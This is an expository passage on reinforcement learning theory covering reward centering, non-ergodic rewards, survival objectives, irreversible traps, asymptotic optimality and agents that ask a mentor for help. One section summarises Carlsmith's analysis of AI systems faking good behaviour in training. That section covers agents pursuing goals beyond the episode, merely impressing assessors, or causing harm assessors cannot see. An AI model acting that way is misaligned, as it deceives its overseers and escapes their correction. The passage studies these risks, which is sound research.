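If the policy has the same average reward from every state, the first term is the same everywhere, and only the remainder shows which states are better. The remainder stays small as γ approaches 1. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) therefore subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, so that the agent learns only the remainder.

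One example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which the step from A to B earns a reward of 3 and the other two steps earn nothing. The average reward is 1 per step.

| State | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Centred value at γ = 0.9 | Centred value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.07 | 101.01 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| B | 8.97 | 98.99 | −1.03 | −1.01 |
| C | 9.96 | 99.99 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

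Raising γ multiplies the ordinary values by about ten and barely moves the centred ones. In the simplest version of the method, the agent keeps a running average R̄ and uses it in every update:

R̄ ← R̄ + β · (r − R̄)

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ (r − R̄) + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the latest reward, s′ is the next state, and α and β are learning rates. In an environment with seven states, centering reduced the error in the agent's estimates much faster than the standard method, especially at the higher γ. Its final error was slightly higher because R̄ kept changing.

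The running average can be wrong when the agent follows one policy while learning about another, because it measures the policy the agent is following. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), which brings back the problem that centering was meant to remove. A second version of centering reduces this error by adjusting the average with the same prediction error that updates the values. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports that centering also helps on larger tasks, although performance still declines as γ approaches 1.

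Centering does not make an agent give more weight to distant rewards. If the harvesting agent subtracts 1 from every reward, including the zeros after the collapse, then at a γ of 0.9 heavy harvesting is worth 9.5 and light harvesting 0, the same gap as before. Centering only makes it easier for the agent to learn with a γ high enough for the collapse to change its choice. An agent that has never seen a collapse also can't predict one from its running average, which approaches 3 during the ten good days.

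### One agent over time and many agents at once

All the objectives so far use an expected value, which is an average over many imagined copies of the agent. A single agent may never experience anything like that average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1% chance of destroying the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps.

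If many new robots each make one trip, the direct route earns about 89 points on average and the safe route earns 80. But a single robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. The single-trip average is misleading because it assumes a new robot for every trip. We can still compare the routes by expected value if we total the points one robot earns across its trips. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total.

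Even over a long horizon, expected wealth can grow while an agent's wealth in a single run shrinks. Suppose an agent bets all its wealth on a fair coin in every round. Heads adds 50% and tails removes 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But in one long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each such pair multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The agent's wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95.

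After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,000, but the median is about 0.5. Only about 14% of agents finish with more than they started with, and very few huge winners account for the high average. Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic if the average over many copies at one moment (the ensemble average) equals the average over one copy's lifetime (the time average). The rewards in this game are not ergodic. Average-reward learning does not solve the problem, because it takes the expected value before averaging over time.

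In an earlier paper, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, let a learner choose what fraction F of its wealth to bet. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round, so it is highest when F is 1. The long-run growth rate is

½ · [ log(1 + 0.5F) + log(1 − 0.4F) ] = ½ · log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

which is highest when F is 0.25. Gamblers know this as the Kelly criterion. An agent that always bets a quarter of its wealth grows by about 0.6% a round.

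A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, was trained for 100,000 episodes, and the learned policy was then run 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median final wealth was 0.00025. When the reward was instead the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645. With a transformation that the agent learned from data, it was 17,517. The learned transformation rescales the agent's running total so that the size of its typical jumps no longer depends on how large the total is. Always betting a quarter of wealth would give a higher median, about 50,000, but nearly all of these agents finished with more wealth than they started with.

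The standard learner had learned to pursue rare, enormous wins, which served its own objective. Its policy averaged about 48,000 over a million runs, compared with about 16,000 over 100 runs for the logarithmic version.

Baumann and colleagues tested the transformation on two common control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. It helped slightly with balancing a longer pole. With a robot arm that had a longer link, only the version using the transformation learned a successful policy. The method needs a complete record of an attempt before it can update, so the learner still needs many restarts to discover what works well in one unbroken run.

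The 2026 paper describes two more remedies. One adds the estimated growth rate of individual runs to the objective. The other makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, carrying its winnings from each choice to the next. So far, researchers have tried all three only in fairly simple environments.

The approach comes from "ergodicity economics", a programme led by Ole Peters that many economists reject. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) argues that an agent that maximises expected utility can be certain to lose utility over time, unless its utility function fits the way its wealth grows. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) replies that for a standard investment problem, maximising growth gives the same answer as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. In his view, the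 theory adds little to work from the 1950s and makes few testable predictions.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, also argue that expected utility requires no assumption about averages over time. They give a counterexample in which a person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that run for three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 each round. The second multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of losing practically everything. Nearly everyone would choose the second process, which almost always leaves the person with $10 million, but its average growth rate is far lower because the rare loss is so extreme.

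These objections do not affect the arithmetic of the coin game, and a designer can use a logarithmic reward without accepting the economics behind it. But the counterexample does expose a weakness in using growth rate as the objective for agents that can die. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any constant chance of losing everything makes the growth rate minus infinity, however small the chance and however short the agent's life. Policies that carry such a risk therefore all score the same, and growth rate cannot identify the safest of them.

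### Survival as a product

A common way to make a learner cautious is to assign a cost to each dangerous step and keep the expected total below a budget. This suits fuel or wear, where one unit used is much like another. Survival is different because the chance of surviving a series of risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one in turn, as in the derivation of Yoshida's reward.

For very small risks, adding up the risks and multiplying the chances of survival give almost the same ranking, but for larger risks the rankings can differ. One 50% risk and ten 5% risks both add up to 0.5, yet the chance of survival is 50% with the single risk and about 60% with the ten smaller ones.

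Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build an objective on the product. Each action in each state has a continuation probability α between 0 and 1, which falls when the agent breaks a limit, such as the safe load on a joint. The agent maximises

E[ α₀·r₀ + γ · α₀·α₁·r₁ + γ² · α₀·α₁·α₂·r₂ + … ]

A violation therefore reduces the current reward and every later one. In the harvest example, suppose a designer treats each day of heavy harvesting as a violation with an α of 0.8. At a γ of 0.9, the value of heavy harvesting falls from 19.5 to 8.3, below the 10 for light harvesting. The agent could then learn to prefer light harvesting without reaching a collapse, but only because the designer knew which action to mark as a violation.

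The agent can also be required to survive with at least a given probability. Enforcing this requirement with a fixed strength amounts to adding a constant to every reward before multiplying by the survival probabilities. If the reward is 1 minus the effort used, the 1 already gives the agent some incentive to survive.

Milosevic and colleagues tested the method on a simulated human body with 90 muscles. It matched human gait about as well as an established method did, and reached its best match after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the established method. On a set of safety benchmarks, it did well where the pattern of violations suited a survival objective, but some tasks needed a budget. The survival score can stay the same while the total cost, which a budget limits, becomes arbitrarily large.

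The "death" in this method is a calculation. In one version, the simulation continues afterwards so the agent can keep practising, but its later rewards no longer count. The method does not guarantee that the agent will avoid any particular dangerous action.

### Consequences beyond the episode

If training consists of separate nine-day episodes, nothing that happens on day 10 affects any update to the agent. Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive" episode is whatever unit the designers give a reward for, such as a game of chess. The "incentivized" episode is the period over which training punishes the agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The two may differ, and only the incentivized episode shows how far ahead training directly pushes the agent to look.

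Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, taking the 1 always earns more that day. He describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that earned more, learned to take the 1. But with certain settings, Q-learning learned to give almost 90% of the time, although it was supposed to ignore later episodes. One way this can happen is that a run of giving days brings in 10 a day and a run of taking days only 1, and this difference can affect the agent's estimates of each action's value.

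Selection outside the main learning process can have a similar effect. If designers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrifice earlier games to win the last one. As Carlsmith understands it, training also encourages language models to prepare for words beyond the next one, so a single predicted word is too short to treat as an episode.

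An agent might also come to pursue goals beyond the episode without direct pressure from training to do so. Suppose training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent that tries to collect as many coins as possible in that time may earn the same reward as one that tries to collect as many as possible over all time, and training might produce the second agent because its goal is simpler to represent. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which never selected for effects a trillion years away but produced some people who care about them.

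Longer episodes do not remove this possibility. An agent trained on month-long episodes still gets no direct signal about the following year. Carlsmith suspects, without much confidence, that longer episodes make longer-term goals more likely because the agent learns to think further ahead. Designers may also want such goals. A company that cannot wait a year to see whether each decision was profitable might reward an agent for decisions that its assessors expect to be profitable. The agent could learn to pursue long-term profit, or merely to impress the assessors. It might also pursue profit in a way that causes harm the assessors cannot yet see.

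Without direct pressure, a long-term goal is most likely to survive training if it reduces reward only slightly within the episode. In the harvest example, an agent that protects the stock earns a reward of 9 over a nine-day episode, while one that exhausts it earns 27, so each time training compares the two behaviours, it pushes the agent away from the sustainable one.

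## Why trial and error carries no guarantee in a single lifetime

An agent with a good long-run objective can still lose everything on its first action, because it has to act before it knows what its actions do. The harvesting agent had to die ten times to learn because the penalty moved back only one day per life. In the example below, the agent learns the result of its choice immediately but can no longer use that knowledge.

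### The heaven-or-hell problem

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) restates an example from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. An agent must choose once between two doors. In World 1, the left door leads to hell, where every reward is 0 forever, and the right door leads to heaven, where every reward is 1 forever. World 2 is the same except that the doors are swapped. The agent cannot go back through either door, and the two worlds look identical until it has chosen.

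Let p be the probability that a learner picks the left door. It has the same information in both worlds, so p is the same in both. The best policy earns T over T steps, which gives these expected regrets:

| First choice | Regret in World 1 | Regret in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | T | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | T |
| Left with probability p | p · T | (1 − p) · T |

The two regrets add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. A learner that tosses a fair coin has a regret of exactly T/2 in both worlds, and no learner can guarantee less. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner has no data before it chooses.

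More options make the problem worse. If only one of k doors leads to heaven, there are k possible worlds, one for each door. The learner's probabilities of choosing each door add up to 1, so in at least one world it picks the right door with a probability of at most 1/k. Its regret in that world is at least (1 − 1/k) · T. With ten doors, that is 90% of everything it could have earned.

Now suppose that someone returns the agent to the two doors once, after H steps, and it remembers what happened. If it chose badly the first time, it takes the other door and earns 1 per step from then on. However long it runs, its regret is at most H, the reward lost in one bad episode. If resets instead happen at random, with probability ε at each step, its expected regret is at most 1/ε.

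Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove the same limit for a controller that must do well in every environment in a given set. They show that a policy whose regret per step shrinks to zero in every environment also achieves the best possible worst-case average reward. But for a set of two worlds like those above, any policy, even one that randomises or remembers its whole history, has a long-run regret of at least 1/2 per step in one of them. Wang and Si attribute this to the agent visiting the deciding state only once.

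### What regret theory assumes instead

Theorists who want guarantees therefore restrict the environments they consider. The best-known result is for UCRL2, an algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues introduced in 2010 for communicating environments. UCRL2 counts where each action has led and keeps the set of all environments that fit those counts. It then follows the best policy for the most rewarding environment in the set, and recalculates as it gathers more data. If the policy earns less than expected, the new data eventually rule out that environment and UCRL2 changes its policy, but in the heaven-or-hell problem this happens only after the agent has made a choice it cannot undo.

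For an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, give the regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues, leaving out constants and logarithms, as

Regret(T) ≤ D · S · √(A · T)

If the agent runs 100 times as long, the bound grows tenfold, so the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth. But the bound is informative only when it is below T, the most the agent could lose if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This requires T to be greater than D² · S² · A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means more than 160,000 steps for a diameter of 20 and more than 16 million for a diameter of 200.

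Better algorithms can reduce this dependence on the diameter but not remove it. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019) cite a lower bound, also by Jaksch and colleagues, on the order of √(D · S · A · T) in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*. The constant K in Boone's logarithmic guarantee also depends on how hard it is to recover from mistakes. For rewards of 0 or 1, Boone shows that K is at most 16 · N · D³/Δ², where N is the number of state-action pairs and Δ measures how far the best policies are ahead of the rest. This bound is finite for every communicating environment but gives no limit when the diameter is infinite.

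*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) extends the guarantees to weakly communicating environments and replaces the diameter with the span, which is how much more total reward an agent can expect if it starts in the best state instead of the worst. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns slightly less than 1 per step in one state and can try to move to another, where it earns 1 per step forever. If the shortfall is 0.1 and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the move takes 100 steps on average and the span is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The diameter is infinite, but this is harmless, as it was with the delivery box.

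Bartlett and Tewari's usable algorithm must be given an upper limit on the span in advance. They also proposed a version that doesn't need one, but Fruit and colleagues later found a major flaw in its proof.

Low regret is possible in some environments that are not weakly communicating, although Wei and colleagues, citing Bartlett and Tewari, call weak communication "necessary" for it. If both doors led to heaven, the environment would not be weakly communicating, because the agent could never get from one heaven to the other, but neither choice would reduce its reward. Bartlett and Tewari argue that no guarantee can cover all environments, because an agent might find itself in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards.

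Wang and Si show how weak communication makes learning possible. Their policy runs a standard learning algorithm for a while, discards all its data, and starts a fresh copy that runs for twice as long. The world is not reset between copies. The policy works because each copy can still earn the best average reward from whatever state the previous one left the world in.

### Unreachable states are not traps

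Fruit and colleagues' 2018 algorithm for "Non-Communicating" environments handles states that the agent can never reach, like those in the taxi simulation. It does not handle traps, although the paper's title might suggest that it does.

The algorithm, TUCRL, rules out reaching unseen states from a state-action pair once it has tried that pair more than about √(t/(S · A)) times by step t without reaching one, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is about 10 tries at step 40,000 and 100 tries at step 4 million. Because the threshold rises over time, it occasionally reconsiders routes it had ruled out. Its regret over T steps grows roughly with √T and depends on the diameter of only the reachable part of the environment.

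The occasional searches are unavoidable because an agent cannot tell an impossible route from a very unlikely one. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both learn efficiently when the route exists and keep regret growing only logarithmically when it doesn't.

The proof for TUCRL assumes that the agent starts in a set of states that can all reach one another. For environments with several separate regions, it assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from anywhere it can go. This assumption excludes both the heaven-or-hell problem and the foot of the stairs. Fruit and colleagues say the assumption is fairly common in practice, but their examples are tasks with resets, such as Atari games and the taxi simulation.

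### Asymptotic optimality and its loophole

Another approach is to allow any environment but ask less of the agent. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it then is:

V⋆(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, V^π is the discounted value of continuing with the agent's policy, and V⋆ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. Both values lie between 0 and 1. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between them to go to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could describe. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time go to zero.

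This measure compares the agent's policy with the best policy, starting both from the agent's current situation. After the agent has chosen the wrong door, no policy earns any reward, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal, even though its regret is still T. The measure that Bowling and Elelimy proposed for continual learners has the same flaw.

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to keep exploring forever. Leike gives an example in which a path to high rewards might open at some unknown step. An agent that explores only a finite number of times could miss it, and each exploration has to last long enough to reach the reward. Thompson sampling meets both requirements. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected gap in value between this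 method and the optimal policy shrinks to zero.

Leike also proves that asymptotic optimality on average leads to low regret if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some conditions. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy loses almost nothing compared with one that behaved well throughout, once t is large. Without recoverability, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain what Leike calls "hidden treasure".

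### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a formal version of this observation in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They define an event as a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent is eventually destroyed. They define a context as a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with a robot at the top of the stairs.

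An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable context keeps recurring and, each time, the same computable policy would cause the event within k time steps with probability at least ε, where k and ε are fixed and ε is above zero. For example, suppose a robot keeps returning to the top of the stairs, where rolling forward for two time steps has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. Its destruction is then accessible infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues say that an event that does not meet this definition "becomes inaccessible".

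The theorem also depends on the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time. Without this assumption, an agent that was already receiving nearly perfect rewards could stop exploring and lose nothing.

The main step is a lemma that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. More precisely, if a recognisable context keeps recurring, the agent will follow every computable policy from that context, for any given number of steps, infinitely many times. The proof is by contradiction:

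1. Suppose that the robot keeps returning to the top of the stairs but rolls forward there only five times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth time the robot rolls forward, after which every reward is 1 forever. A computer program could describe this world, so the agent has to become optimal there too.
3. The robot never rolls forward a sixth time, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
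4. In the second world, it therefore keeps passing up a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap never vanishes.
5. The agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The same argument works for any other number of attempts. For a policy that lasts several steps, Cohen and colleagues apply the argument one step at a time. If the agent completes all but the last step infinitely often, it has infinitely many chances to take the last step and must do so at least once.

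The theorem follows because, if destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent makes infinitely many attempts at the policy that could cause it. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible.

Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer destroy itself, though they accept that the word would not suit a chess program. The word can also be too strong for a physical agent. If a staircase is the only danger to a robot, a permanent gate at the top makes the robot's destruction inaccessible but takes away very little of its ability.

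A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but only if the dangerous context takes up a positive share of the agent's time. Opportunities that came only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would be too rare. Both versions of the theorem apply to any event, so neither depends on an exact definition of destruction.

It was already well known that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues' result is stronger because it shows that even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker goal, dooms the agent.

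### How far the proofs reach

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose, as before, that one of ten actions is fatal in every state, but the agent now explores at random with probability 1/t at step t instead of a constant 10%. Its chance of survival is about 47% after 1,000 steps and 24% after a million. That chance still goes to zero in the limit, but many such agents would outlast any realistic period of use. In the heaven-or-hell problem, however, the loss comes with the first action.

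Both proofs also concern the worst case for a learner that rules nothing out. If an agent has good reason to be 99% sure that it is in World 1, it can take the right-hand door and expect to lose only 1% of T, though it would still lose everything in World 2. The lemma depends on hypothetical worlds in which one more attempt brings endless reward. An agent that considers such worlds impossible, or too unlikely to be worth the risk, does not have to try everything.

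The idealised agent AIXI can behave this way. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a simpler agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent initially considers it 50% likely that the reward will stay at 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and never finds out if the action starts giving a reward at step 200.

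Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous and could never find out.

Prior beliefs protect an agent only if they are roughly right. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from a given policy leads to hell. As long as the agent expects more than some small amount of reward from the policy, it never departs from it and so never discovers that the fear is baseless. For example, it might keep predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. This is an extreme form of the mistaken fear that Martin and colleagues described.

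A designer can also aim for less than optimality, or give the agent outside help. Cohen and colleagues do both with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor. Other researchers have limited exploration to actions the agent can probably undo. That works only if the agent can predict which actions it can undo, and in the heaven-or-hell problem it can't undo any.

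Real environments are often safer to explore than the ones in these proofs. A driver whom Lyft sends to the wrong district can drive back. Dangers also tend to resemble one another and to come with some warning, so an agent that has seen one staircase may avoid falling down the next. The two doors, by contrast, give no clue. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, the standard regret guarantees are a reasonable guide.

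Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming recoverability "may have led us entirely astray" in designing safe ways to explore. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another kind. But an algorithm designed as if every mistake were reversible can fail catastrophically when one isn't, because it doesn't account for catastrophes. They also suggest that the difficulty is fundamental and will not disappear as AI advances, because their theorem covers such general environments.

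The prediction is less convincing than the warning about recoverability, because the theorem applies to agents that become optimal in every computable world, and a more capable agent could have better reasons to rule some of those worlds out. The warning applies even where nearly all mistakes are reversible. If a building's control system can undo 999 of its 1,000 possible actions, nothing in an optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 makes it avoid the irreversible one, and it may try that action because it has no data on it.

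## Guarantees for learners that can ask a mentor for help

In the heaven-or-hell problem, an agent that can ask someone who knows the right door needs to ask only one question. Several researchers have proved that agents with this kind of help can do well in a single lifetime with traps and need help less and less often. These proofs rely on strong assumptions about the helper and the environment.

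### Three kinds of assumption

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assumptions behind existing guarantees into three kinds. The most common is that the agent can recover from every error, either because the environment is communicating or because someone resets it. The paper also puts measures such as asymptotic optimality in this group, because they ignore the loss from earlier errors.

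A smaller group of papers assumes that the agent already knows enough to be safe. In some, the agent has a complete list of the actions that cause catastrophe. In others, it has one safe policy to fall back on and is reset periodically.

The rarest assumption is that the agent can ask a mentor what to do. The agent may otherwise know nothing about the environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) argues that using a mentor is often the practical way to give an agent prior knowledge. A person who can do a task has the necessary knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a formal rule. A mentor can act on that knowledge while the agent watches.

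### Mentee and its successor

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee in response to their own theorem about destruction. Mentee starts with a list of possible environments and a list of possible mentor policies. It assigns a probability to each item and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. When it acts for itself, it does whatever it currently expects to earn the most reward.

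At each step, Mentee also estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act. It measures this in bits, by how far its beliefs would move. For example, if it thinks the mentor is equally likely to be someone who always turns left at a junction or someone who always turns right, watching one turn provides one bit, and watching a second provides nothing. The probability of deferring to the mentor is

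β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · G(m, k) }

where G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The sum runs over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1, and η sets how readily the agent defers. Including estimates from earlier steps makes the mentor more likely to stay in charge for a whole stretch of m steps. The weights add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1.

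Cohen and colleagues prove two results, both of which hold with probability 1:

β → 0

lim inf ( V^Mentee(hₜ) − V^mentor(hₜ) ) ≥ 0

In the long run, Mentee stops asking and does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both on Mentee's lists. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep expecting to learn a substantial amount forever. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice and switch if its own policy earned less.

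Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it learned to return to the rewards. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

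The guarantees are weaker than this test might suggest. They don't specify how long Mentee will take to match its mentor. They also compare the two from Mentee's current situation, so if Mentee is already in a trap, it only has to do as well as a mentor in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it could still destroy itself by taking an action it mistakenly believes is good.

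Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make the agent's own choices safer too. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward could be as low as −L. Suppose L is 100 and the agent has learned to expect 0.9 per step. If it believes a new scheme has a 99% chance of earning 1 per step and a 1% chance of earning −100, the scheme's expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step, so the agent keeps doing what it knows. If the best value it can predict falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the prediction recovers.

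Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never causes a new kind of event before a mentor has caused it, provided that a short computer program could recognise the event. The guarantee might not cover a disaster that only a long program could recognise. They also prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above 0. As with Mentee, the agent is compared with how the mentor would do starting from the agent's own situation.

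The agent also needs a lot of mentoring. If no mentor is in charge at step t, the agent hands control to one with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. By these formulas, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a mentor is in charge about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

### Regret bounds for finitely many states

Kosoy's agent has a guarantee on regret, which includes the loss from falling into a trap. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing a finite-state environment and a mentor's policy. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state the mentor has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

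At the start of each short interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act and learns from the mentor's choice.

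The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. If every action is safe, a mentor that chooses at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and the agent still learns to act nearly optimally. An agent that always deferred to this mentor would keep losing reward at the same rate.

Kosoy's bound on average regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of questions grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times as long, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of questions rises tenfold. The regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, the bound is informative only for horizons of more than a million steps, even if we ignore its other factors.

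*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019) describes a learner that gets help by requesting a trial run of a policy it specifies, rather than by asking what a mentor would do. For a large class of environments with traps, the algorithm's regret grows as √T, while the total length of its trial runs grows only as log T. The helper must be able to show where a policy leads, which may be easier for a good simulator than for a human adviser.

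Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) points out that these bounds also depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of trial runs grow in proportion to T. Both Kosoy's method and the trial-run method require a finite set of states, so with enough time an agent could ask about every one. A robot in a real home, by contrast, may never see exactly the same camera image twice.

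### Avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell designed a model for agents that keep meeting new situations. In each round, the agent observes an input, such as an X-ray image, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. Its payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of these payoffs, and the agent's regret compares its chance with the mentor's on the same inputs:

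Regret = log P(mentor avoids catastrophe) − log P(agent avoids catastrophe)

A regret of 0.01 means the agent's chance of survival is about 1% lower than the mentor's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

This goal is much stricter than the usual one. In ordinary online learning, a total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds would be a good result, because the average is only 0.01 per round. But an agent with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds is almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. This is possible because the agent can use a more cautious strategy when more rounds are planned.

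To avoid asking about every new input, the agent has to apply old answers to similar cases. The assumption that it can do so is called local generalization. Let π^m be the mentor's policy and let x and x′ be two inputs. Then

| μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in safety if the agent faces x but takes the action that the mentor recommended for x′. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if the mentor says to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. With an L of 0.05 per millimetre, doing so would add at most half a percentage point to the risk.

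Even with this assumption, the agent can't always become independent of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an example in which inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range they divide into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other.

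If the agent asks Q questions in T rounds, they use about √(Q · T) sections. This is far more than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. The regret comes to roughly

(T/2) · L/(4√(Q · T)) = (L/8) · √(T/Q)

Suppose L is 1, the mentor is perfectly safe, and the number of questions grows as T^(2/3). In a million rounds, the agent asks 10,000 questions and has about a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In a trillion rounds, it asks 100 million questions, but its chance falls to about 4 in a million. In general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks to zero, so does its worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe.

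The example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result assumes the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. One measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of answers. Rules of the form "ignore every spot smaller than c" have a VC dimension of 1. In the example with many sections, the VC dimension grows without limit as T increases.

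If the VC dimension is finite, the result also requires some randomness in the inputs, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. This randomness isn't needed if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor.

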